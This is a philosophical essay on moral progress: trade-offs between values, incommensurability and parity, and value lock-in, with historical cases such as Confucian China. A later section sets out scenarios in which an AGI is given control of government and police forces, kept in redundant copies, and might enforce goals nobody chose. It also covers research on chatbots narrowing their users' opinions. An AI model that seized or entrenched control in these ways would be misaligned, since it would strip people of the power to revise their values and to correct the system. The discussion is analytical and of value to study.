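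Her other example comes from Alison Wylie, a philosopher who studies archaeology. In the mid-twentieth century, many archaeologists assumed that societies grow in a fixed order, from bands to tribes to chiefdoms to states. They applied this assumption to the great earth mounds that Native American peoples built in eastern North America, and concluded that some of the sites were the capitals of chiefdoms or early states, which had grown steadily and then collapsed. Later researchers went back to old field notes and reopened old trenches. They found that the sites had grown and shrunk repeatedly, and that people had abandoned some of them when they were supposedly most powerful. Earlier archaeologists had missed this because of the same theory that helped them interpret the mounds.

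Both cases support the claim that success can blind people to alternatives, but they do not show that the success required this blindness. The archaeologists could have tested a second theory on the same mounds, which would probably have improved their work. Newton's followers could have predicted the orbits of the planets without forgetting Aristotle.

In both cases people also recovered what they had neglected, or something like it. Wylie's archaeologists could correct the mistake because the notes and the trenches were still there. A way of life is harder to recover. Even if an anthropologist recorded every detail of how the Crow counted coup, a reader of her notes would not be able to do it. The comparison with science may therefore understate how much a moral change can destroy, though it also makes such destruction seem necessary more often than it is.

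### Enough for everyone or equal shares

Heng's main historical case is the human rights movement since the 1970s. She draws on the historian Samuel Moyn, whose book *Not Enough* (2018) distinguishes sufficiency from equality. Sufficiency means that everyone has enough food, water, housing, health care, education and other necessities, while equality means that people do not differ too much in how much they have. Moyn argues that the human rights movement took up sufficiency and largely left out equality, just as many countries were becoming more unequal.

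Heng thinks this was more than an oversight. A campaign for sufficiency focuses on what each individual needs, whereas equality concerns how people stand in relation to one another. She also thinks a poor country needs a strong economy to provide everyone with enough, and that this favours free markets and private investment, which make some people much richer than others. Her example is China, where the gap between rich and poor became much wider as the country moved from a fairly egalitarian communist economy to a market economy.

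Her other example is Brazil, where patients can sue the government for treatment. Heng reports that courts more readily accept claims from individuals than claims about the welfare of communities, and that most of the claims come from more developed areas, such as Rio de Janeiro and Rio Grande do Sul. She concludes that such lawsuits remain a privilege of the middle and upper classes. The evidence is mixed. João Biehl and colleagues (2016), in *The Judicialization of Health and the Quest for State Accountability*, examined 1,262 lawsuits over medicines in Rio Grande do Sul and found that most of the patients were poor and relied on public defenders.

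The loss of equality does not seem to have been necessary. A society could in principle give everyone enough and nobody much more than anyone else, and some countries have come closer to this than Heng's account would lead us to expect. South Korea and Taiwan grew rapidly from the 1960s while keeping inequality fairly low, partly because earlier land reforms had given farms to tenants. In Brazil itself, poverty and income inequality both fell in the first decade of this century.

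Heng has a better argument about very poor countries. If a government puts equality first and discourages investment, it may leave everyone equally poor. If it puts sufficiency first, it may create a rich class that later resists sharing. She calls this a predicament because either choice may harm a great many people. But the conflict comes mostly from scarcity, so it should ease as a country becomes richer. A rich class may still have the power to block redistribution and prevent the country from pursuing equality, but this is a political danger that reformers can fight.

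Human rights advocates also probably did not cause the inequality. China's leaders, for example, were not responding to human rights campaigners when they opened their markets. Moyn himself does not hold the movement responsible for the rise of free-market policies, but complains that it had little to offer against them. Heng also oversimplifies when she speaks of widening global inequality. Economists such as Branko Milanović have found that inequality among all the people of the world fell early in this century, mainly because incomes rose in China and other large Asian countries, even though many individual countries became more unequal.

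Some philosophers would deny that anything of value was lost. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that people have enough, and that having the same does not matter in itself. Heng notes the usual reply that how much a person needs depends partly on what others have. When a school expects homework online, a girl without a computer falls behind, although her grandmother never needed one. Some inequality can therefore leave people without enough, which gives even Frankfurt a reason to worry about it.

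### Secularisation

Heng's other main case is secularisation. She accepts that secularism has freed people from religious control. A secular state is also supposed to be neutral among systems of belief, but she reports that many religious people do not find it neutral. They think society treats reason as the proper guide in public life and faith as a private opinion, much like a belief in astrology.

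Heng is most interested in people caught between religious and secular life. A young man from a devout family who stops believing may lose his place in the community that raised him. If he stays, his secular friends may think he is backward, and he may feel that he is living a lie. People with a purely religious or purely secular background seldom face this, so she thinks they often fail to understand it. She does not propose to reverse secularisation, which she thinks cannot simply be undone.

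She finds a similar strain among the Urapmin, a small community in Papua New Guinea that the anthropologist Joel Robbins studied after their conversion to Christianity. The Urapmin had judged people by how well they built and looked after relationships, but their new morality required each person to attend to his own sins. Someone who did so faithfully looked selfish by the older standard, while someone who kept up his relationships looked intrusive by the new one. Many Urapmin found it hard to feel that they were living well by either. This kind of distress is not peculiar to secularisation, since the Urapmin were becoming more religious in the Christian sense.

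Secularisation involves several losses, some more avoidable than others. The most clearly unavoidable is the loss of a faith that everyone takes for granted. In *A Secular Age* (2007), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asks why it was virtually impossible not to believe in God in the Western society of 1500, when many people now find unbelief easy or even inescapable. A believer today usually knows thoughtful people who do not share her faith. She may believe as firmly as her ancestors did, but she cannot return to their position of never having met an alternative. No policy could restore such unquestioned faith to a society whose members are free to leave the religion and say why.

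The low standing of religion in public life is easier to change. Since 2004, French law has barred pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious symbols, such as headscarves. England lets many pupils wear them and funds thousands of religious schools, yet people there are still free not to believe, so secular freedom evidently does not require the French rule.

The young man's trouble falls somewhere between these. He cannot both believe and disbelieve, and no reform will change that. But his family could still welcome him at the table, and his friends could stop sneering at the devout. Heng also describes Muslim women who have gained freedom and strength while holding firmly to their religious convictions. Their example counts somewhat against her own account, because it suggests that choosing one side does not always mean sacrificing the other. In a later article published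 under her family name, *Explaining Moral View Change* (Ying, 2025), she argues that no single moral system fully determines a person's morality, because people test new moral views against the values they care about most. This gives a reason to expect cases like these women's.

### Objections to the dual character view

Heng argues against judging history by liberal values, but her argument relies on equal dignity, which is itself a central liberal value. She traces her version of equal dignity, which recognises what is distinctive about each person, partly to ancient cultures of honour. This does not help her much, because honour in those cultures depended on inequality, and a hero's wreath given to every man in the city would not have honoured anyone.

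She could reasonably reply that equal dignity does not belong only to liberals, since many Christians believed in the equality of souls long before there was a liberal state. But if equal dignity is a standard for everyone, then a society that comes to respect it more fully has improved in at least one respect. Abolition is a clear case. Heng can accept this, because she says she rejects only the step from "this society realised a liberal value" to "this society made progress", not every ground for claiming moral progress.

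Heng is less clear about whether gains and losses can be compared. In a footnote she says she will remain neutral, but elsewhere she describes values as "equal and incomparable". In Chang's terms, options cannot be both. Heng probably means that people who live by different values deserve equal respect, which leaves open whether the gains and losses can be compared. On that reading, her argument shows that a judgment of progress has to take the losses into account, but not that the judgment is wrong or impossible.

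A defender of the problem-solving model can also treat a neglected value as one more problem to solve. Moody-Adams discusses a Chicago policy that integrated public housing to make access to housing fairer. Many of the most motivated residents moved away, and a once thriving neighbourhood became one of the least safe in the city. She concludes that reformers should expect new problems and prepare to deal with them. Reformers could respond the same way to inequality, or to the isolation of a young man who has left his faith.

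A theory of progress can measure change by more than one value. Buchanan and Powell think there are several types of moral progress that do not reduce to one another. In a paper reported in LSE's *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), Rafael Ruiz argues for a pluralist theory and against the view that progress is mainly about extending moral concern to more beings. Sodoma accepts that Europeans used the idea of progress to support colonialism, but she keeps the idea.

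Heng considers the objection that she has only improved the problem-solving model. She replies that her view changes what people look for. Historians and philosophers would start with the people whose values lost out instead of asking how to advance liberal values. She also argues that pragmatists, who judge moral ideas by whether they improve people's lives, should welcome this change because it would help those whose troubles now go unnoticed. Both replies are sensible, but they bring her quite close to Kitcher, because someone who notices a neglected group and looks for ways to help it is solving a problem.

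Heng's strongest answer is that some conflicts have no solution, so each attempt to repair a loss causes another. Of her cases, only parts of secularisation fit this description well. She could press harder on another difficulty for the problem-solving model. Kitcher's inquiries usually begin when somebody resents something, but closing off a value can eventually leave nobody who resents its loss. The first workers to lose their Sundays could complain, but their grandchildren may see nothing to complain about, since they never learned what a shared day of rest was like. A society that waits for complaints would never ask whether they were missing anything.

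## Comparing what was gained with what was lost

Even people who remembered everything their society had given up would have to compare the losses with the gains. Dan Egonsson, a philosopher at Lund University, doubts that pluralists can do this for morality as a whole. In a 2018 encyclopedia entry, he wrote that people who think moral values can be incomparable and incommensurable will probably "dismiss the possibility of a comprehensive judgment about progress in morality". Progress is change for the better, so if neither the old society nor the new one is better, the change was not progress. Henrik Andersson quotes this worry in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress* (2023) and argues that it is less serious than it seems.

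Musschenga and Meynen give the example of a Latin American government that moves a people out of the Amazon rainforest so that it can mine gold or drill for oil. The country becomes richer, but a unique way of life disappears. Forcing people off their land is wrong in itself, which makes this case easier to judge than it first looks. It would be harder if the young had gradually chosen to leave for schools and wages in the city.

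### Three ways a comparison might fail

Musschenga and Meynen's three meanings of "incommensurability" give three versions of Egonsson's worry. One is that the societies before and after a change may be incomparable, even in a single respect. Some writers think modernisation has brought both gains and losses in freedom, for example. Andersson replies that ups and downs do not prevent a comparison. A badminton player may improve, get worse with tendonitis and improve again after it heals, but we can compare her skill at any moment with her skill at the start. He sees a difficulty only if freedom has several parts. If people gain freedom of religion and lose freedom of speech, the idea of freedom may contain no rule for combining the two into one judgement.

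Another possibility is that no gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, as economic gains cannot make up for lost lives. Andersson thinks this happens only when there is no rule for combining the values, so he treats it as much the same problem. But a loss can be irreplaceable even when the comparison is easy, as he allows in a footnote. A day with his family may be better than a day alone and still not give him what solitude would have. Chang also points out that a person who chooses the better option may lose something irreplaceable. A widow who remarries may be happier than she has ever been, but her second husband does not replace her first. So a moral change can be progress even if it involves an irreplaceable loss.

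The lack of a common unit is the least serious obstacle to comparing gains with losses. People can call abolition progress even though nobody can put a figure on how much better it is to be free than enslaved.

### Better in what respect?

According to Egonsson, a complete claim of moral progress specifies who made progress, in what respect, and compared with what, such as an earlier date. Andersson connects this with Chang's view that every comparison must be made in some respect. So if we cannot tell whether people have become freer, Andersson suggests asking a more specific question, such as whether they have more personal freedom. He finds it hard to believe that two societies could not be compared in any respect, not even labour rights or the emancipation of women.

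Andersson says that if neither society is determinately better for freedom as a whole, there has been no progress in freedom, or at least it is indeterminate whether there has been. He thinks this might even encourage people to aim for a society that is clearly better than the old one.

This is a good defence of the concept of moral progress, but it concedes most of what a defender of the trade-off reading wants to say about particular changes. A narrower question may also be easier only because it leaves out whatever made the original one hard. The move from village to city was progress if we ask only about personal freedom and decline if we ask only about help between neighbours, but neither answer helps much in deciding whether the move was worth it. Andersson accepts that this last question may have no answer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that people need for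 a good life and does not reduce them to one. On her view, he says, we can measure progress only in one capability at a time, unless all ten improve together.

In *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016) describes a case in which naming the respect in which each option is better does not tell you which to choose. You could spend your whole salary on an expensive hobby, which would be good for you, or give some of it to charity, which would be good but not necessarily good for you. Giving is better with respect to your moral progress and the hobby with respect to your enjoyment, but comparing them in either respect would settle the choice in advance. If what is good for a person and what is simply good do not reduce to anything more basic, there may be no unbiased respect in which to compare the options. Rønnow-Rasmussen tentatively concludes that people in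 this position have to make a decision because they cannot make an unbiased comparison.

Andersson admits that his earlier strategies fail here. He cannot even say that there has been no progress, because without an unbiased respect in which to compare, it is unclear what unbiased progress would be. He replies that the problem is more fundamental than moral progress. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick argued that duty and self-interest rest on different principles and sometimes conflict, and any theory of how to live has to deal with that conflict.

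How much Rønnow-Rasmussen's difficulty matters for judging history depends on what counts as moral. The narrow conception of morality covers only how people treat others, so it already fixes the respect in which we compare past and present. Britain lost lives and spent money on its campaign against the slave trade, so the campaign may have been bad for Britain. But we can call it moral progress without finding a neutral standpoint between Britain's interests and the good of the enslaved. The difficulty returns when people ask whether life as a whole has become better, as they do when they compare the village with the city, because that question covers both what people owe to others and what is good for themselves.

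### Neither better nor equal

The small improvement argument, which Raz applied to careers, also applies to moral progress. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Eve, who has lost her prejudices over the past few years, and Charlie, who has become very compassionate. Suppose that neither has made more moral progress than the other. If Eve had become slightly less prejudiced still, she would have made slightly more progress than she did, but, it seems, still not more than Charlie. If their progress had been equal, that small improvement would have put her ahead of Charlie. So their progress is not equal either.

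Perhaps one of them has made more progress and we do not know which. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, doubts that ignorance explains all such cases, because they arise even when a person is judging something she can hardly be wrong about, such as what she likes. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find that neither tastes better to her, and that whipped cream improves the pie without making it better than the sorbet.

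Other philosophers, such as John Broome, attribute such cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that Eve has made more progress than Charlie. Chang grants that the small improvement argument alone does not rule this out.

She herself believes options like these are often on a par. She thinks people find parity puzzling because they assume value works like weight, where one thing must be heavier than another, lighter or the same. When one dessert is better than another, the difference in value between them has a size and favours one of them. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither.

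Chang also needs to show that such options are comparable at all. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she imagines a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to someone hopeless, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits vagueness. It resembles the argument that a heap of sand would survive the loss of any number of grains, because losing one grain never seems to destroy it.

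Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity suits comparisons between societies. He holds that one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. One person might then reasonably prefer to live in the village and another in the city.

### An invented example

Four invented societies each have a score out of ten for freedom and another for community. People may reasonably give freedom any weight from 0.4 to 0.7, and the rest goes to community. A society's total is the sum of its two scores, each multiplied by its weight. One society is better overall than another only if its total is higher at every permitted weight.

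| Society | Freedom | Community | Total at 0.4 on freedom | Total at 0.7 on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the old village | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| B, the city | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| C, the city with close neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| D, the rebuilt village | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Each society's total changes linearly with the weight, so a society with the higher total at both ends of the range also has the higher total at every weight in between.

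Suppose a village that scores 3 on freedom and 8 on a competing value turns into a city that scores 8 on freedom and 3 on the other value. Someone who gives freedom a weight of 0.4 rates the village 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.0 and the city only 5.0, so she thinks the change was for the worse. Someone who gives freedom a weight of 0.7 rates the village 4.5 and the city 6.5, so she thinks it was for the better. Both weightings are reasonable, so there is no overall verdict on the change.

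Suppose the village turns into C instead. Community falls from 8 to 6, and people who loved village life lose something real. But C has the higher total at every permitted weight, by 6.8 to 6.0 at one end of the range and by 7.4 to 4.5 at the other, so the change is progress despite the loss. A critic who denied this would have to show that a reasonable person could think the loss outweighed the gain, which is much harder than showing that there was a loss.

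C is also better than B, since it has the same freedom and more community. If the villagers could have had C but ended up with B, they made an avoidable mistake, even though nobody can say that B is worse than the village they left.

### Steps that do not add up

Suppose the city's grandchildren are lonely and try to rebuild the village. They recover most of it, but some of the old customs have been forgotten and the new rules are a little stricter. Call the result D. At a weight of 0.4 on freedom, D scores 5.5 and the city (B) scores 5.0. At 0.7, D scores 4.0 and the city 6.5, so the move from B to D is not determinately better or worse overall either. But D is worse than the original village (A) in both respects, and its total is half a point lower at every weight. The society has ended up worse than it began, although neither step was determinately for the worse.

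Each generation may have improved things by its own values. People who gave freedom a weight of 0.7 had good reason to leave the village for the city, and grandchildren who gave it a weight of 0.4 had good reason to leave the city for D. Yet both generations would judge D worse than the village where the family started.

The same steps in reverse, from D to B to A, would be progress. So we may be able to judge a long change as a whole even when we cannot judge either half. If every step is better at every permitted weight, and the range of weights stays the same, the whole series must also be an improvement. But progress in one value tells us little about whether a change is progress overall. The move from A to B was plainly progress in freedom, and Kitcher and Moody-Adams think we can make local judgements of this kind, but we still cannot say whether the move was an improvement overall.

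Vagueness and parity explain the decline from A to D differently. If it is only vague how much freedom matters, at least one of the two steps was for the worse, but it is indeterminate which, because the move to the city was a loss at any exact weight below 0.5 and the move to D was a loss at any exact weight above 0.45. If the city was on a par with both villages, neither step was for the worse, even though the two together were.

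Philosophers have discussed the same pattern in individual lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a musician who switches to a legal career, and later to a musical career slightly worse than her first. She can justify each switch. Broome finds this puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once, because if she disowns the earlier one, she has simply changed her mind. Others reply that a career needs commitment, so having chosen music gives her a reason to stay with it.

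These answers are harder to apply to a society, because the people who make the later choice often did not make the earlier one. They have no earlier choice of their own to disown, and they may feel no commitment to what their grandparents chose. To notice the decline, they would have to compare D with a village none of them ever saw.

### What the numbers assume

Scoring freedom and community out of ten assumes that a point of each has a definite meaning. The weights then set an exchange rate between the two. A point of freedom is worth one point of community when freedom's weight is 0.5, two-thirds of a point at 0.4, and two and a third points at 0.7. People can disagree about the rate, but the example assumes that one exists.

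Somebody also has to decide which weights are reasonable. A villager who put only 0.25 on freedom would give her village 6.75 and C only 6.5, so she would count the change to C as a decline. We can call it progress only if we exclude her view. There may be good moral grounds for doing so, such as what the village does to daughters who want to leave, but because the grounds are moral, Heng would probably suspect liberals of setting the limits to suit themselves. It is also hard to believe that a weight of 0.4 is reasonable and 0.39 is not.

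Adding up the scores assumes that each point of community is worth the same no matter how much freedom or community people already have. But closeness may be worth less when nobody is free to leave, and losing the last few ties to one's neighbours may be worse than losing a few of many. Chang allows that the quality and quantity of a value often interact in ways that simple addition would miss.

Joshua Gert used ranges differently. He gave each thing a range of possible values and counted one thing as better than another only if its whole range was higher. This rule would give the wrong result in the invented example, because the old village is better than D in both respects but their totals overlap, running from 4.5 to 6.0 for the old village and from 4.0 to 5.5 for D. Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that Gert's rule breaks basic principles of comparison. She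 adds that only one model of this kind could allow for parity, and that this model has an implication people might reasonably reject.

A pluralist could keep the pairs of scores and refuse to weight them. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026), a conference paper, represents a complex value such as creativity as a list of numbers, one for each dimension. Without weights, we could still say that D is worse than A and that C is better than B, because the worse option scores no higher on either value. But we could no longer call the move from A to C progress, because the community score fell. This amounts to the strict rule that Kitcher rejected, under which hardly any large change would count as progress.

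Some pluralists object to weighing gains against losses at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz noted that people are typically indignant if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thought this was because people who would put a price on companionship are not capable of that kind of companionship, not because it is worth more than the money. Something similar may be true of village life, in that a man who keeps working out how much freedom he gives up for his neighbours is already less of a neighbour to them.

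Elizabeth Anderson argues that overall comparisons are sometimes pointless. A woman who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which of them is worth more. Anderson thinks a comparison that would serve no practical purpose is neither true nor false. Verdicts on whole eras are a plausible example. As Musschenga and Meynen remark, nobody today has to choose, or could choose, between the sixteenth-century Dutch way of life and the modern one.

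According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang replies that people sometimes do have to make the comparisons that Anderson sees no good reason to make. A village council deciding whether to build a road to the city has to choose between more freedom and a closer community, whether or not it compares the two. But its members could discuss what they owe to the young people who want to leave and to the old people who would stay. They might reach a decision they could justify to both groups without showing that the road would make the village better overall.

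## How a set of values could be locked in

Value lock-in would prevent people from reconsidering their society's values, or trying to restore earlier ones, for a very long time. Without lock-in, if a village council builds a road to the city and comes to regret it, the villagers can argue about closing it, and their grandchildren can try to restore the old customs, even if they recover only some of them.

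### Lasting, path-dependent and locked in

Values can last without being locked in. Parents nearly everywhere care for their children, and presumably would have however history had gone. Other values are path-dependent, meaning people hold them because of earlier events that could easily have turned out differently. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill cites an estimate, based on household surveys from the late 1990s, that 34 per cent of Indians but only 3.6 per cent of Brazilians were vegetarian. He warns that such figures are unreliable but thinks the difference is real and has deep historical roots. The difference is not locked in, because people in both countries can change their diets.

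Lock-in also requires the range of likely futures to narrow. Because it can narrow to different degrees, there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence. The values that eventually prevail need not be in force when lock-in occurs. In an example from MacAskill's Forethought essay, one country comes to dominate the world. Its government might change many times afterwards, but its victory could still largely determine which values eventually prevail.

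Lock-in varies in how long it lasts, how much it covers and how hard it is to reverse, and it can be severe in one of these ways without being severe in the others. The Khmer Rouge tried to control nearly every part of Cambodian life, and few of their subjects could resist, but they held power for less than four years. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity. That rule has lasted since 1949 and is very hard to change by legal means, but it covers one country and leaves Germans free to disagree about most things. Writers who worry about value lock-in are concerned with a case that would be severe in all three ways.

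### How one culture displaces others

MacAskill thinks cultures compete somewhat as species do. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) describing several ways one culture can displace another. MacAskill considers conquest the most dramatic and perhaps the most likely. Rulers also destroy rival values at home. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

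Migration spreads values more gently. When people move to a richer or freer country, their children often adopt its values, and the culture they left loses members. A culture can also become more common because it helps people survive in a new environment or because its members have more children. If two groups start out equal in size and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other stays level, the growing group will make up about 88 per cent of the total after a century. This assumes that children keep their parents' values, and many do not.

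None of these processes requires anyone to win an argument. A society's values may spread because it has more children or a faster-growing economy, though MacAskill stresses that neither makes it morally better.

If a single value system spread everywhere, most of these pressures would stop. No foreign rival could conquer its members or attract their young people, and they would have no other society to compare with their own. But they could still disagree among themselves. The Catholic Church had few organised rivals in Western Europe around 1500, and the challenge that split it came from one of its own friars, Martin Luther. So locking in a worldwide value system would also require some way of dealing with dissenters and with children whose values differ from their parents'.

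### Confucianism in China

MacAskill's main historical example is ancient China. From about the sixth century BC, thinkers from rival states debated how people should live and how rulers should govern, in what historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians emphasised ritual and duties to family and ruler. Mohists thought people should care for everyone impartially, while Legalists wanted strict laws, heavy punishments and a powerful state. MacAskill concedes that the name is misleading because there were far fewer than a hundred schools and they borrowed freely from one another.

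Legalism seemed to have won when the state of Qin, which followed Legalist advisers, conquered the other Chinese states in 221 BC. The Qin government burned books and executed scholars, though modern historians doubt the traditional story that it wiped out Confucian influence. The dynasty collapsed after fifteen years, and the early rulers of the Han dynasty that followed mixed Daoist beliefs with Legalist policies and Confucian ritual.

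Historians long credited Emperor Wu with making Confucianism the state doctrine in the second century BC. MacAskill instead follows Liang Cai, who counted the Confucians in high office. She found only six in Wu's reign of about fifty years, but twelve in Xuan's twenty-five-year reign, which began in 74 BC. If she is right, Confucianism was still a minority position at court long after the Qin had fallen, and later Confucians invented the story that they had triumphed earlier.

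How long Confucianism dominated China depends on what we count. A video by A Happier World, based on MacAskill's book, presents it as the choice of every dynasty after the Qin until the last one fell in 1912, which would make about 2,100 years. But after the Han dynasty collapsed in AD 220, many rulers favoured Buddhism or Daoism, and Confucianism regained its intellectual lead only under the Song dynasty, which began in 960. Song thinkers also changed it considerably, partly in response to Buddhism. The government used their interpretation in the examinations for official posts from 1313, with interruptions, until it abolished the examinations in 1905. Even during this period, Confucianism governed public life more than private religion, in which Buddhism and Daoism remained important.

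China's Communist government suppressed Confucianism after 1949, but Confucianism has since revived. In the World Values Survey, people in countries with a Confucian heritage, such as China and South Korea, still give similar answers to many questions. MacAskill calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He also cut from his book some striking claims about the very long-lasting effects of past events, after a review he commissioned left him unsure of the statistics behind them.

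Chinese Confucianism was extremely persistent, at least as an official doctrine, but it was not locked in for good. It lost its position after European powers and Japan defeated China in a series of wars and many Chinese reformers concluded that the old learning could not save the country. This supports MacAskill's view that outside competition is a major cause of moral change. A worldwide value system would face no outside competition.

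In his review on Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser notes that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire controlled China, and he sees a similar combination of political division and new ideas in Renaissance Italy. He thinks MacAskill pays too much attention to technology and too little to the institutions that sustain or suppress a variety of values. Writing, for example, helped preserve the Confucian classics, but it also let people record many more competing ideas.

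### A constitution that enforces itself

Every regime so far has depended on people who age, die and disagree with their predecessors. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove this weakness.

MacAskill summarises their argument in the Forethought essay by imagining a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It then gives that AGI control of the government, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution and refer hard cases to the AGI. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. The machines may change as they learn, so the government periodically starts up an original copy of the AGI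 to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

The argument that values could be locked in relies on computers' ability to copy information almost perfectly. People can still play the version of the video game Pong that Atari released in 1977, although the machines it was written for are long obsolete. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to pursue a set of values and enabled it to defend itself, it could keep pursuing them for at least millions of years.

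A single country could do this within its own borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do. All of these plans would work only if engineers could give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. If they failed, an AGI powerful enough to enforce a constitution might enforce goals that nobody had chosen.

### More control and fewer disruptions

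MacAskill's essay adds other ways technology could give people more control over the future, such as by greatly extending their lives. If Stalin had been able to make digital copies of himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with them, and no leader with different ideas would ever have succeeded him.

Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens he had designed to be loyal. The physicist Max Planck suggested that a new scientific theory usually gains acceptance when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If morality changes the same way, well-meaning parents could stop moral change, even without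 a dictator, by giving their children the best values they know.

People might also alter themselves. A religious believer could choose to make her faith immune to any future evidence, and a member of a political movement might face pressure to prove his loyalty by making it permanent.

Other developments would reduce the chance of an unexpected event removing those in control. New inventions have often upset established powers, but this would stop if a society had discovered nearly everything there was to discover. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for floods or epidemics. A single dominant power would have no foreign enemies. Even several powers could remain in place indefinitely if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, as MacAskill thinks it might be between distant star systems. The powers that settled those systems first could then keep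 them.

MacAskill uses these possibilities to answer the objection that history has always been in flux. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change. To show that change will stop, he needs the more specific claim that death, invention and foreign rivals have caused most of it and that technology could remove these causes.

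### Control that extends itself

A government could achieve lock-in by repeatedly extending its hold on power, without a million-year plan. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to keep power for ten years. In that time it develops the means to keep power for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls the point at which a government can keep extending its control "lock-in escape velocity". A government could reach it well before anyone has built a machine that can enforce a constitution forever.

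Suppose that a government's first term lasts about ten years, that each later term is twice as long as the one before, and that the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every term. It would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or just over 10,000 years, but would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first term and halved in each later one, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. To have a good chance of keeping power forever, rulers would therefore have to become more secure quickly, and nobody knows whether they could.

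MacAskill speculates that the American founders may already have started a process of lock-in. Their constitution has helped some liberal values last for more than two centuries, and if the United States led the development of AGI, it might build institutions that preserved those values much longer. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *Will MacAskill*, he points out that the same constitution could have entrenched something terrible, since politicians once proposed an amendment to protect slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but too few states ratified it.

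### Chatbots that repeat their users' opinions

Values might also narrow without anyone trying to control them. Companies train chatbots on what people write and on which answers people prefer, and people then ask the chatbots for advice. Laboratory experiments have found that using a language model to write or search can shift people's opinions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what may happen when people and chatbots repeatedly influence each other.

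In one illustration of their mathematical model, 100 people each estimate the same quantity from their own imperfect measurements. Each person tells a chatbot her estimate and how confident she is in it. The chatbot combines the reports, and everyone treats its answer as new evidence. But the answer already includes each person's own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes too confident. She then reports this extra confidence to the chatbot, which passes it on to everyone else.

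Whether the error grows depends on how much the chatbot and the users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each user's report and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's answer. Each round trip between the users and the chatbot multiplies the recycled confidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If both weights are 0.05, the result is 0.25, so the recycled confidence fades and the group gradually finds the true value. If both are 0.2, the result is 4, and the recycled confidence grows much faster than new measurements can arrive, so the group stays close to the value it inferred from the earliest measurements.

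Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false value whenever the result is above 1. With 100 users, weights only a little over 0.1 are enough. The proof does not establish how large the error will be, so the group could end up very near the truth. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less in larger groups, which would weaken the effect.

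The model fits questions that have a true answer. If people can reasonably prefer either the village or the city, there is no true answer to miss, and the danger is instead that one reasonable view crowds out the others.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with different opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert who secretly got its views from the group. On all four topics they tried, the group came to agree on a fairly extreme position. But each simulated person was a language model that the researchers had told how far to trust the expert, so this is weak evidence about how humans would behave.

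Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through a third-party website. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a newer version of a model, since each new version had learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

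They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check whether a change in who was using the site had caused the result. All six of their measures of variety fell after new versions appeared, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The data also show what people asked a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who learns that a chatbot is good at answering one kind of question may ask it fewer questions of other kinds without changing her mind. The models in the study are several generations old. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

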